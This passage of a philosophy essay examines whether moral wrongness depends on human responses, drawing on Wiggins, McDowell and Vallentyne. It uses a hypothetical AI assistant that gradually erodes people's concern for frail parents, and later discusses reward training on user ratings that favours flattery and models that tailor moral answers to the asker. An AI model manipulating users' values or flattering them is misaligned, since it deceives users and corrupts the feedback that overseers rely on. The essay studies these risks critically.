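Wiggins's treatment of colour in his 1976 lecture "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life" suggests a reply. He treats colour as dependent on human perception, but not as a relation to humans. Only creatures who see roughly as we do could have our concept of red or take an interest in it, but calling a gate red describes the gate. Being taller than Anne is a relation to Anne, so if she grows, the gate may stop being taller than she is without itself changing. But the gate would not stop being red just because everyone became colour-blind.

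The simple dispositional view of colour contradicts this claim about the gate, and Brynjarsdóttir notes that philosophers have long disputed whether two otherwise identical things must have the same colour in different possible worlds. So the comparison can't prove that values stay the same when people change, but it does show how a concept can depend on creatures like us without being about us.

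Wiggins applies a similar thought to values in his reply to the saying that man is the measure, quoted in *Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity and 'Des Cannibales'*. He says that human beings have arrived at the scale, but it isn't up to us where a particular action falls on it. We can compare this to the metre, though Wiggins doesn't. The metre dates from revolutionary France, and with a different history we might have had a different unit, but a mountain's height doesn't change when a country gives up the metric system.

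"Our" can therefore identify the response we are talking about without requiring that we actually have it. A rigidifier, by contrast, makes the responses of 2030 the standard, so most people in 2030 can't be wrong about abandonment, at least in the conditions the account specifies. If "our" only identifies a concept, everyone who has the concept may misapply it, just as every surveyor in a country may get the height of a mountain wrong.

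However, people in 2030 keep their own concepts fixed when they ask about an act in 2050. In an old riddle, you have to say how many legs a dog has if you call its tail a leg. The answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. We keep our own meaning of "leg" even when we imagine people who use the word differently. We do this with every word when we talk about other times, including "river" and "seven", so it gives the people of 2030 no special authority over morals. People in 2050 use their own concepts to judge us in the same way.

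Patkowski's objection is harder to answer, because she asks what makes it correct to apply a concept one way rather than another. A defender of McDowell can reply that Wittgenstein's point applies to all words, so if depending on shared customs made moral truths relative to those customs, it would make 7 + 5 = 12 relative to them too. Patkowski anticipates an appeal to McDowell's wider views, and says that a compelling moral theory should be able to stand without them. That demand would be fair if her objection rested only on claims about morality, but it starts from a general view about rules, so McDowell is entitled to answer it with one as well.

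Even so, the objection probably succeeds in borderline cases. The 2030 concept of neglect may not settle whether a son neglects his father by leaving him with a machine that keeps him fed, clean and amused. If people later apply the word to such sons, or decline to, they may be shaping the concept as much as finding out what it always covered. An assistant could push usage either way, and perhaps neither usage would be mistaken. But the helpless man whom nobody visits is a clear case of neglect, since people learn the word from cases like his. People who exempt his daughter aren't extending the concept to a new kind of situation.

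### What rigidification does to wrongness

Vallentyne's main argument is about what rigid accounts amount to. Their defenders hope to avoid mysterious moral facts by grounding wrongness in people's attitudes. He thinks that once we fix the attitudes, wrongness no longer depends on them:

1. A rigid account specifies, once and for all, whose responses count and in what conditions.
2. In those conditions, some feature of acts produces disapproval. Suppose it is leaving a dependant to suffer.
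3. Since the responses that count never vary, an act at any time or in any possible world is wrong exactly when it has this feature.
4. If two properties necessarily belong to the same things, they are one property.
5. So being wrong simply is having this feature, and nobody's responses are any part of it.

He compares this with water. We might explain the word "water" by pointing to the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers. That stuff is H₂O, and it would still be water if people drank something else. Likewise, the responses of 2030 only help us locate a feature of acts, and acts may still have that feature after everyone has lost those responses. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism, even though Lewis calls his own rigid account subjectivist.

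This explains why an assistant can't change what is right under an account rigidified to 2030. It also shows that objectivity isn't enough. Vallentyne allows the feature to be a long list of features joined by "or". If the people of 2030 were prejudiced, their list might include being a daughter who leaves a helpless father but not being a son who does, and that standard would still be as objective as the chemistry of water.

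Much also depends on how the account picks its date. On one version, "wrong" refers to the responses of the speaker's society at the time of speaking, so it works rather like "now". Someone who says in 2030 that abandonment is wrong and someone who says in 2050 that it isn't can then both be right, just as "it is raining now" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Each speaker applies one fixed standard to acts of every period, but the assistant has changed which standard people apply. Vallentyne mentions a possible solution, which ties all later uses of the word to its first use, as a person's name is tied to a christening. This would also fix a date, and a less attractive one than 2030, because nobody knows who first called something wrong or what they disapproved of.

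Brynjarsdóttir objects that the comparison with water is about words. "Everest" and "the highest mountain on Earth" pick out their object in different ways, but they don't pick out two kinds of mountain. Likewise, the difference between rigid and flexible *terms* doesn't give us two kinds of property. She reaches a similar conclusion from her account of subjectivity, on which a property is subjective when a thing has it because people respond to it. She calls this the "because-I-say-so" factor. Suppose we define redness as whatever causes the sensation of red in humans as they are today. Things could then be red tomorrow even if a disaster killed everybody overnight, so this kind of redness lacks that factor.

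The no-priority view doesn't fix anyone's responses, so Vallentyne's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But an opponent could adapt the argument's fourth step. If acts merit indignation because of their features, there must be some enormous list of the features that merit it. Necessarily, an act would merit indignation exactly when it had a feature on the list. By Vallentyne's way of counting properties, meriting indignation and having a feature on the list would then be the same property, and the no-priority view would be a kind of objectivism too.

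Wiggins and McDowell could accept this label if it meant only that whole populations can be wrong about value. They would add that nobody could write the list, or extend it to a new case, without the sensibility that makes sense of it. The items would look unrelated to someone who had never felt indignation. Vallentyne acknowledges in a note that some philosophers deny that such lists have any "natural shape". He also grants that a rigid account may help explain our *concept* of wrongness even though the property itself doesn't include responses. This is fairly close to the no-priority claim that we can't understand a value apart from the response it merits.

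The two views still treat responses differently. Under an account rigidified to 2030, researchers could study that year's adults, record what made them indignant and never consult anyone's feelings again. On the no-priority view, people still need their responses to find out what merits which response, and they keep correcting those responses, so no such record could be final. McDowell's own rigid formula doesn't change this, because the dispositions it mentions are dispositions to respond to things as they merit.

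### Disagreement or another concept?

When adults in 2050 say that the daughter did nothing wrong, they may be denying what people in 2030 asserted, or they may mean something else by "wrong". In Brynjarsdóttir's simple example of this ambiguity, Emma says Grover is funny and Harriet says he isn't. If "funny" means funny to the speaker, both may be right, but then they haven't disagreed.

*Wiggins on Ethical Objectivity*, a short commentary, raises a similar problem for Wiggins. It interprets him as a constructivist, for whom a moral judgement is true if it survives scrutiny in light of the judge's other values. Suppose someone sees a child drowning in a pond. The judgement that she ought to rescue the child may be true for a kind observer and false for an egoist. The two observers are then answering different questions, and it is hard to see why they would argue. According to the commentary,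 Wiggins avoids this problem by relying on human nature, where a Kantian would rely on reason. People share enough basic concerns, such as compassion and fairness, for many moral questions to have common answers.

On the constructivist interpretation, an AI that could change those concerns could leave people without common answers. But that interpretation fits poorly with Wiggins's remark that it isn't up to us which concept an action falls under. On the no-priority view, fitting the judge's other values isn't what makes a judgement about the father true. People do need some common concerns to understand one another's moral questions. An assistant that destroyed these concerns would leave people unable to ask whether the daughter was callous, but it wouldn't make the answer "no".

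Before we conclude that two populations disagree, we also have to know what they are doing. Wiggins (2005), in *Objectivity in ethics; two difficulties, two responses*, replies to Mackie's argument that moral codes vary too much between societies for morality to be objective. In the version in his book *Ethics*, he draws on Montaigne's sixteenth-century essay about the Tupinambá of Brazil, who killed and ate some of their prisoners of war. Montaigne reported that they did this for revenge, not food. He condemned it, but thought it less barbarous than the tortures his own countrymen inflicted on living people in the name of religion. Wiggins concludes that different customs may or may not amount to a moral disagreement, and that we should first find out what the acts mean to the people who perform them.

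A visitor to 2050 should ask the same question. Perhaps daughters move away because neighbours on every street check on the old three times a day. Then the custom could have changed without any change in the moral outlook. But in the running example, nobody checks on the old and everyone knows it, so this explanation doesn't apply.

Wiggins thinks it may be better to ask which verdicts could, "on the basis of reasonable persuasion, command agreement", than to rely on those everyone already accepts. No survey in any year could answer this, and agreement that the assistant produced by weakening a feeling would not count. Montaigne's essay contains an example of influence that hardly looks like reasonable persuasion. The Tupinambá saw the Portuguese bury captives to the waist, shoot arrows at them and then hang them. They reasoned that these foreigners, who had spread so many vices in the region,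 must be greater experts in revenge than they were, so they began to copy the method, which was crueller than their own.

It is less clear whose agreement matters. If reasonable persuasion only has to work on the people of 2030, we are fixing a date again. If it has to work on the people of 2050, after the assistant has reshaped their outlook, it may fail however good the reasons are. On the commentary's account, Wiggins regards objectivism as a kind of faith that disagreement can diminish when people persist in moral reflection, and he refuses to make predictions. The no-priority view can allow for persuasion failing if we treat agreement as evidence. If people who can weigh the reasons come to agree, we have some ground for thinking they are right, but their failure to agree would not change what the father's need merits.

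To tell whether people in 2050 still have our concept of wrongness, we would have to look at how they use the word "wrong". If they call theft and cruelty to dogs wrong, blame people for these things and feel guilty when they do them, they use the word much as we do, and so they disagree with us about the father. "Callous" may have changed more. After the stepwise change described earlier, a helpless person's need has no bearing on whether people call an act callous, so they hardly mean what we mean by the word. People in 2050 might therefore contradict us when they say that the daughter did nothing wrong, but not when they say that she wasn't callous, because they would mean something different by "callous".

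If they disagree with us, at least one side is mistaken, and a mistaken belief stays mistaken however many people come to hold it. The assistant has changed what people believe about abandonment, but not whether abandonment is wrong. If the mistake is theirs, someone might also get them to see it, since they are still asking the same question we are. The mistake may instead be ours, and then nothing we feel in 2030 makes our verdict right.

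If they have a different concept, "abandonment is not wrong" may be true in their sense of the word. It doesn't follow that the daughter was free to leave in our sense, because changing what a word means doesn't change what is right. The people are in a worse position, though, because they no longer have any view about whether the father was wronged, so they have no false belief that anyone could correct. The company behind the assistant could truthfully say that it had not led them into a moral error on this question. A critic who wanted to argue with them would first have to teach them the concept, starting with the cases that still bother them, much as parents teach small children what "unfair" means.

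## Could an AI apply these standards, or only predict human verdicts?

If making people indifferent to a frail father doesn't make it right to leave him, an AI whose goal is to do what is right gains nothing by making them indifferent. But this protects people only if the AI can tell what the father's situation merits. If people condemned abandoning him in 2030 and accepted it in 2050, an AI that could only predict their verdicts would count it as wrong in 2030 and acceptable in 2050, even if the AI had caused the change.

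In two early papers, McDowell argues that nobody could write down moral knowledge as a set of rules, and that someone outside a moral outlook may be unable to see what the things it condemns have in common. These arguments bear on whether an AI could do more than predict human verdicts, but McDowell had human beings in mind, so applying them to machines extends them.

### Why a list of rules would not be enough

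Engineers might try to give an AI the moral outlook of 2030 as a list of rules, starting with "Never leave a helpless parent alone". A daughter breaks this rule when she runs out to fetch a doctor, so the engineers add an exception for getting help. Then a father with a few weeks to live asks to spend one evening alone at home, and the amended rule requires his daughter to refuse.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that such repairs could ever produce a complete code. His argument runs roughly as follows:

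1. A kind person can reliably tell what kindness requires, so her kindness is a sort of knowledge.
2. If rules could express this knowledge, someone could get the right answers by applying them mechanically.
3. However carefully anyone drew up the rules, there would be cases in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about how to live.
4. So rules can't express what she knows.

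The virtues also depend on one another. Kindness usually means paying attention to people's feelings, but sometimes someone's rights matter more. A father may be upset that his carer is taking a week off, although she is entitled to it. A kind person has to recognise such cases, so a code for kindness would need to include a code for fairness, and eventually one for every other virtue.

McDowell thinks the third step will seem plausible to anyone without a prejudice in favour of rules, but he doesn't prove it. A defender of rules could say that we haven't tried hard enough to find them. McDowell therefore asks why people expect to find rules at all. He thinks they assume that a person who judged without a general principle couldn't really be consistent.

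McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both our understanding of the instruction and his. McDowell concludes that we can't explain our confidence in one another by supposing that a rule operates mechanically in each of us. In his view, we go on in the same way because we share a sense of what is similar to what. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who traces this to shared interests, feelings and humour, or "all the whirl of organism".

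If even arithmetic depends on shared responses, then depending on them is no special weakness of moral judgement. But this dependence makes consistency harder for a machine to test than it seems. A woman who minds about a thirsty dog but not about a helpless father is inconsistent only if the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, and a program can't establish that just by comparing descriptions of them.

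None of this rules out present-day AI, because language models don't work through a list of moral rules. They learn from enormous numbers of examples, and some philosophers who doubt that morality rests on principles have cited neural networks to support their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a view on which a perfect moral judge would need far more than principles and the ability to apply them. A language model may have learned more than that, but what it learned could still differ from what a moral judge needs.

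### What an outsider might miss

In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell considers whether someone who didn't share a moral outlook could learn to apply its concepts. His opponents are R. M. Hare and Mackie. As he understands them, they divide moral judgement much as Blackburn does, into noticing a value-free feature of an act and taking an attitude towards it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, reconstructs McDowell's objection, which in simplified form is this:

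1. If a value-free feature corresponded to every value concept, an outsider could learn to spot the feature and apply the concept to new cases without making any value judgements.
2. It isn't plausible that an outsider could do this.
3. A ready explanation is that no such feature exists. Callous acts have their callousness in common, and nobody could pick out just those acts in value-free terms.

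Philosophers call a concept of this kind "shapeless". Roberts gives the example of tact. Slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying and drawing attention to yourself. Interrupting someone may be impolite but still tactful if it saves her from an embarrassing mistake. An outsider who had noticed only that tactful people speak softly and wait their turn would get this case wrong.

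McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in tact unless they also differ in some other way. One might infer that the value-free facts must fix which acts are tactful, but the premise guarantees only that a tactful act differs in some way from a tactless one. The tactful acts could still lack a common feature that an outsider would recognise.

This argument is weaker than it may seem. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, points out that McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against shapelessness and offers no positive argument for it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that, for all we know, values are shapeless. He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't unique to values. Perhaps nobody could say what all pains have in common without using psychological words. If a machine can nevertheless learn to apply the word "pain", shapelessness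 alone is no reason to think it couldn't learn "callous".

The second step also does not explain why an outsider would fail. Roberts notes that a value-free pattern might exist but be very hard to detect without making the relevant value judgements. A machine that had processed millions of conversations might find such a pattern even if a human visitor never did.

In a note to *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell says that a person can get a sense of how an outlook seems from within without holding it, if it is close enough to her own. A historian who would never fight a duel may still be able to tell which remarks would have led to one, partly because she knows what it is to be insulted. It is unclear whether an AI has anything comparable to draw on.

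### Learning the pattern from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think moral concepts must have a pattern that people can learn. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they describe how ordinary information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly, then change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life. When we find out that many more people died because she broke it, we return to our original verdict.

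Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their main argument, which he goes on to criticise:

1. People have finite minds and learn a concept from a finite number of examples.
2. After enough examples, they can apply the concept correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people have latched on to.

Wrong acts may have something untidy in common. Wittgenstein thought that games share nothing except overlapping similarities. Suppose one game resembles a second because both are competitive, the second resembles a third because both use a ball, and the third resembles a fourth because both involve luck. Then each of the four games is competitive, uses a ball or involves luck. Similarly, every wrong act might have at least one feature from a very long list.

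Tsu cites Jay Garfield's objection that human minds are limited, so we could only learn a pattern that was fairly short and clear, yet hardly anyone has even tried to state one for games. This objection applies less to a machine, which can learn patterns far too complicated for anyone to write down. If wrong acts share a value-free pattern, an AI may be better able than we are to find it, and may not need to feel indignation to do so.

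However, an AI that learns from human verdicts could learn to identify either acts that merit indignation or acts at which people happen to feel it. The two coincide wherever people judge well, so we can't tell from examples of good judgement which one the AI has learned to identify.

Where people judge badly, examples of their verdicts favour the wrong pattern. In the neighbouring country described earlier, most adults in 2030 were indignant at daughters who left a helpless father, but not at sons who did. If developers score an AI on how well it predicts these verdicts, it will score best by treating sons and daughters differently. An AI that also condemned the sons, because it had worked out that the father is just as cold in either case, would score lower.

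Children learn from imperfect judges too, and some come to judge better than their teachers. McDowell is struck that they need only a few cases and some explanation of why a certain response was called for. He thinks this is enough because pupils and teachers share a human nature and a way of life. An AI shares far less of these with us, but the text it learns from contains many such explanations. That text includes the reformers' arguments as well as the majority's opinions, so an AI could in principle use the arguments to criticise the opinions. It could also learn to predict both without treating either as a reason for anything.

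### What language models respond to

A system that understands callousness may give the same answers as one that imitates people who understand it, so it is hard to tell them apart by asking questions. Researchers can also look inside a model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) studies how a model completes the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The parts of the model that affect its answer might respond to the moral content, to any judgement about how people should behave, or only to the word "morally".

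They tested 14 freely available models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. For the main test, they wrote pairs of short phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. The phrases in each pair differ by a few words, and one is better than the other by some standard. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the purpose of the study, and 227 pairs passed. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 concerned prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and 40 did not concern anyone's conduct.

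The researchers had already picked out ten "attention heads" in each model because they strongly affected its moral answers. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier words. The researchers measured a head's effect by copying its output from one phrase of a pair to the other and recording how much the model's answer changed.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| The heads' share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, with "morally" in the prompt | 1.00 |
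| The same ratio without "morally" | 0.90 |
| How much of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts disappeared when researchers removed the heads (400 scenarios from an existing ethics test) | 37–39 per cent, against 1–3 per cent for ten random heads |
| How often a model's top choice for the kind of standard at stake matched the human raters' | 81–92 per cent |

The heads that matter when a model judges a theft are therefore the same ones that matter when it judges a rude remark or a risky shortcut. They also played a large part when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question. The researchers separately examined "features", recurring patterns that another program had extracted from the models' activity. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt. Anyone who relied on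 such a feature to detect moral problems might miss an assistant that described abandonment as "stepping back".

Removing the heads also weakened the models' answers when nothing in the prompt asked for a verdict, so the results don't show that the models respond only to words of this kind. The models had some information about which standard was at stake, and it slightly affected their moral answers. When the researchers interfered with this information in eight models, the preference for the better phrase in a moral pair fell by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. The models also often gave more weight to a harm to others than to the same harm to oneself.

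Using the same components for morals and manners doesn't count heavily against a model either. Liga and colleagues point out that psychologists disagree about whether human moral judgement is a separate capacity or one use of a more general one. McDowell treats all the virtues as a single ability to recognise what situations require, although he doesn't include good manners.

The study can't show whether the models grasp merit, because the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four of the five raters chose the intended phrase as better. In such easy cases, people's verdicts presumably match what the act merits. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier work, including some more favourable findings that have the same limitation. For example, according to a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, people may think a model's moral advice is as good as a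 professional ethicist's, or better, but this shows only that they approve of the advice.

The same survey also cites less favourable results. Nunes and colleagues found in 2024 that models' judgements of particular cases didn't always match the general principles they endorsed. Simmons reported in 2022 that models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If an AI defends the daughter to one user and condemns her to another, it isn't responding to the father's need, which is the same in both conversations. Newer models may do better, but these tests are more relevant than easy cases because they can show when a model's verdicts don't follow the reasons.

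A more direct test would use cases in which nearly everyone was wrong. Researchers could train a model only on texts from a society that accepted slavery, then describe to it in detail what slavery did to people. The texts would contain plenty of sympathy for other people who suffered. If the model extended this sympathy to slaves without an example to copy, that would be some evidence that it could follow a reason beyond the verdicts it learned from.

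### An AI that goes by approval

An AI that can't tell what merits indignation has to rely on a substitute, most obviously human approval. Its builders could use verdicts recorded in 2030. The AI couldn't alter these without tampering with the records, but they would preserve that year's mistakes and might not cover a father whose son leaves him with a care machine. If the builders use current approval instead, the AI can alter it by changing people. Predicting what people would approve of if they were calm and well informed doesn't solve this problem, because the adults of 2050 are already calm and well informed.

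It matters whether the AI treats approval as its goal or as evidence of what is right. A doctor who wants to lower a patient's fever doesn't cool the thermometer, because that wouldn't change the fever. An AI that treated approval as evidence would likewise have a reason not to interfere with it, and to discount any approval it had produced itself. In clear cases, it could do this without much moral understanding. If people would have become calm about frail parents whether those parents were well fed or starving, their calm is no evidence of how the parents are doing.

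In harder cases, an AI could not simply discount every opinion it had influenced, because it would then also ignore people it had convinced with a good argument. To keep those opinions and discard the others, it has to distinguish giving reasons from manipulating, which requires some ability to recognise a moral reason. An AI without that ability could detect that approval had changed between 2030 and 2050, but not whether people's moral understanding had improved or worsened.

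### An AI with a sensibility of its own

The alternative is an AI that can itself recognise what a situation calls for. McDowell's account of this ability gives some support to both those who think a machine could have it and those who think it couldn't.

He describes moral perception largely as seeing which fact matters. A woman on her way to a party learns that a friend is in trouble. She could dwell on the party or on the friend, but if she is a good friend, the trouble stands out to her. She doesn't need to think of her response as kind, or even have a word for kindness. By this description, a machine might have moral perception. Suppose an AI reliably picked out the father's helplessness as the fact that mattered, picked out the relevant facts in unfamiliar cases too, and changed its verdict when someone gave it a good reason. If someone denied that this AI saw what mattered, we could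 fairly ask what else it would have to do.

One answer is that an AI would have to care in order to apply these standards. For McDowell, someone who sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters is already moved by it, and at that moment the party gives her no reason to go. A system that labelled the father's need "important" and then did whatever its owner paid for would not have seen the need in this sense. Its failure would show in its actions, so we could hope to detect it.

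A sceptic might also use McDowell's variation on Wittgenstein's example of adding 2. A man reaches 1,000 and correctly continues with 1,002 and 1,004, but he no longer seems to himself to be going on in the same way, and it feels as if mere habit has replaced his reason. An AI might apply the word "callous" correctly to every new case and still be like this man, or have no sense of going on in the same way at all. The shared interests and feelings that Cavell describes belong to creatures who get cold and age, and a sceptic will doubt that anything else could really share our concept.

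McDowell's papers don't settle this dispute. The father's safety may depend less on whether the AI feels anything than on whether it would keep judging correctly after the people around it had stopped. But if people judge well *because* they share certain feelings, we can't assume that a machine without those feelings will keep agreeing with them in untested cases.

If an AI did have a moral sensibility, it would have acquired it through training, so we would also have to ask about that training. Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, describes the account of human development that goes with McDowell's view. Learners at first conform to a correct practice without having reasons for it, then gradually come to understand it, and finally master it rationally. If children can begin with praise and frowns, it isn't a decisive objection to an AI's outlook that it began with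 scores. As with the daughter whose mother trained her to visit her grandfather, we can ask whether the AI can now give good reasons that affect what it does, whether its outlook would survive its learning how its developers trained it, and whether the training followed the merits.

A particular concern is whether the training rewarded replies on their merits. Companies have used people's ratings to train their models, and people tend to rate flattering replies above critical ones. Similarly, a parent who smiled whenever her son agreed with her, and frowned whenever he told her she had been unfair, would not be teaching him fairness.

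The assistant's influence could make this worse over time. Suppose that by 2040 it has made its users somewhat less concerned about frail parents, and its developers train the next version on those users' ratings. The new version will learn to give soothing answers, which will make users even less concerned, and their ratings will then shape the version after that. By 2050, the AI and its users may agree completely about the father, but neither's verdict would be independent evidence for the other's. The AI would also lack the outside correction that a child with a bad upbringing can get from a teacher or neighbour who had a better one, because everyone it learns from uses it.

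McDowell thinks his view should make people humble, because moral reality is "immensely difficult to see clearly" and selfish fantasy distorts our vision. An AI with a sensibility of its own would have similar grounds for humility if it knew its developers had rewarded it for pleasing people. It could look for people whom no assistant had influenced, ask them about the old man, and consider their reasons even when giving their answers would have earned it a low rating.
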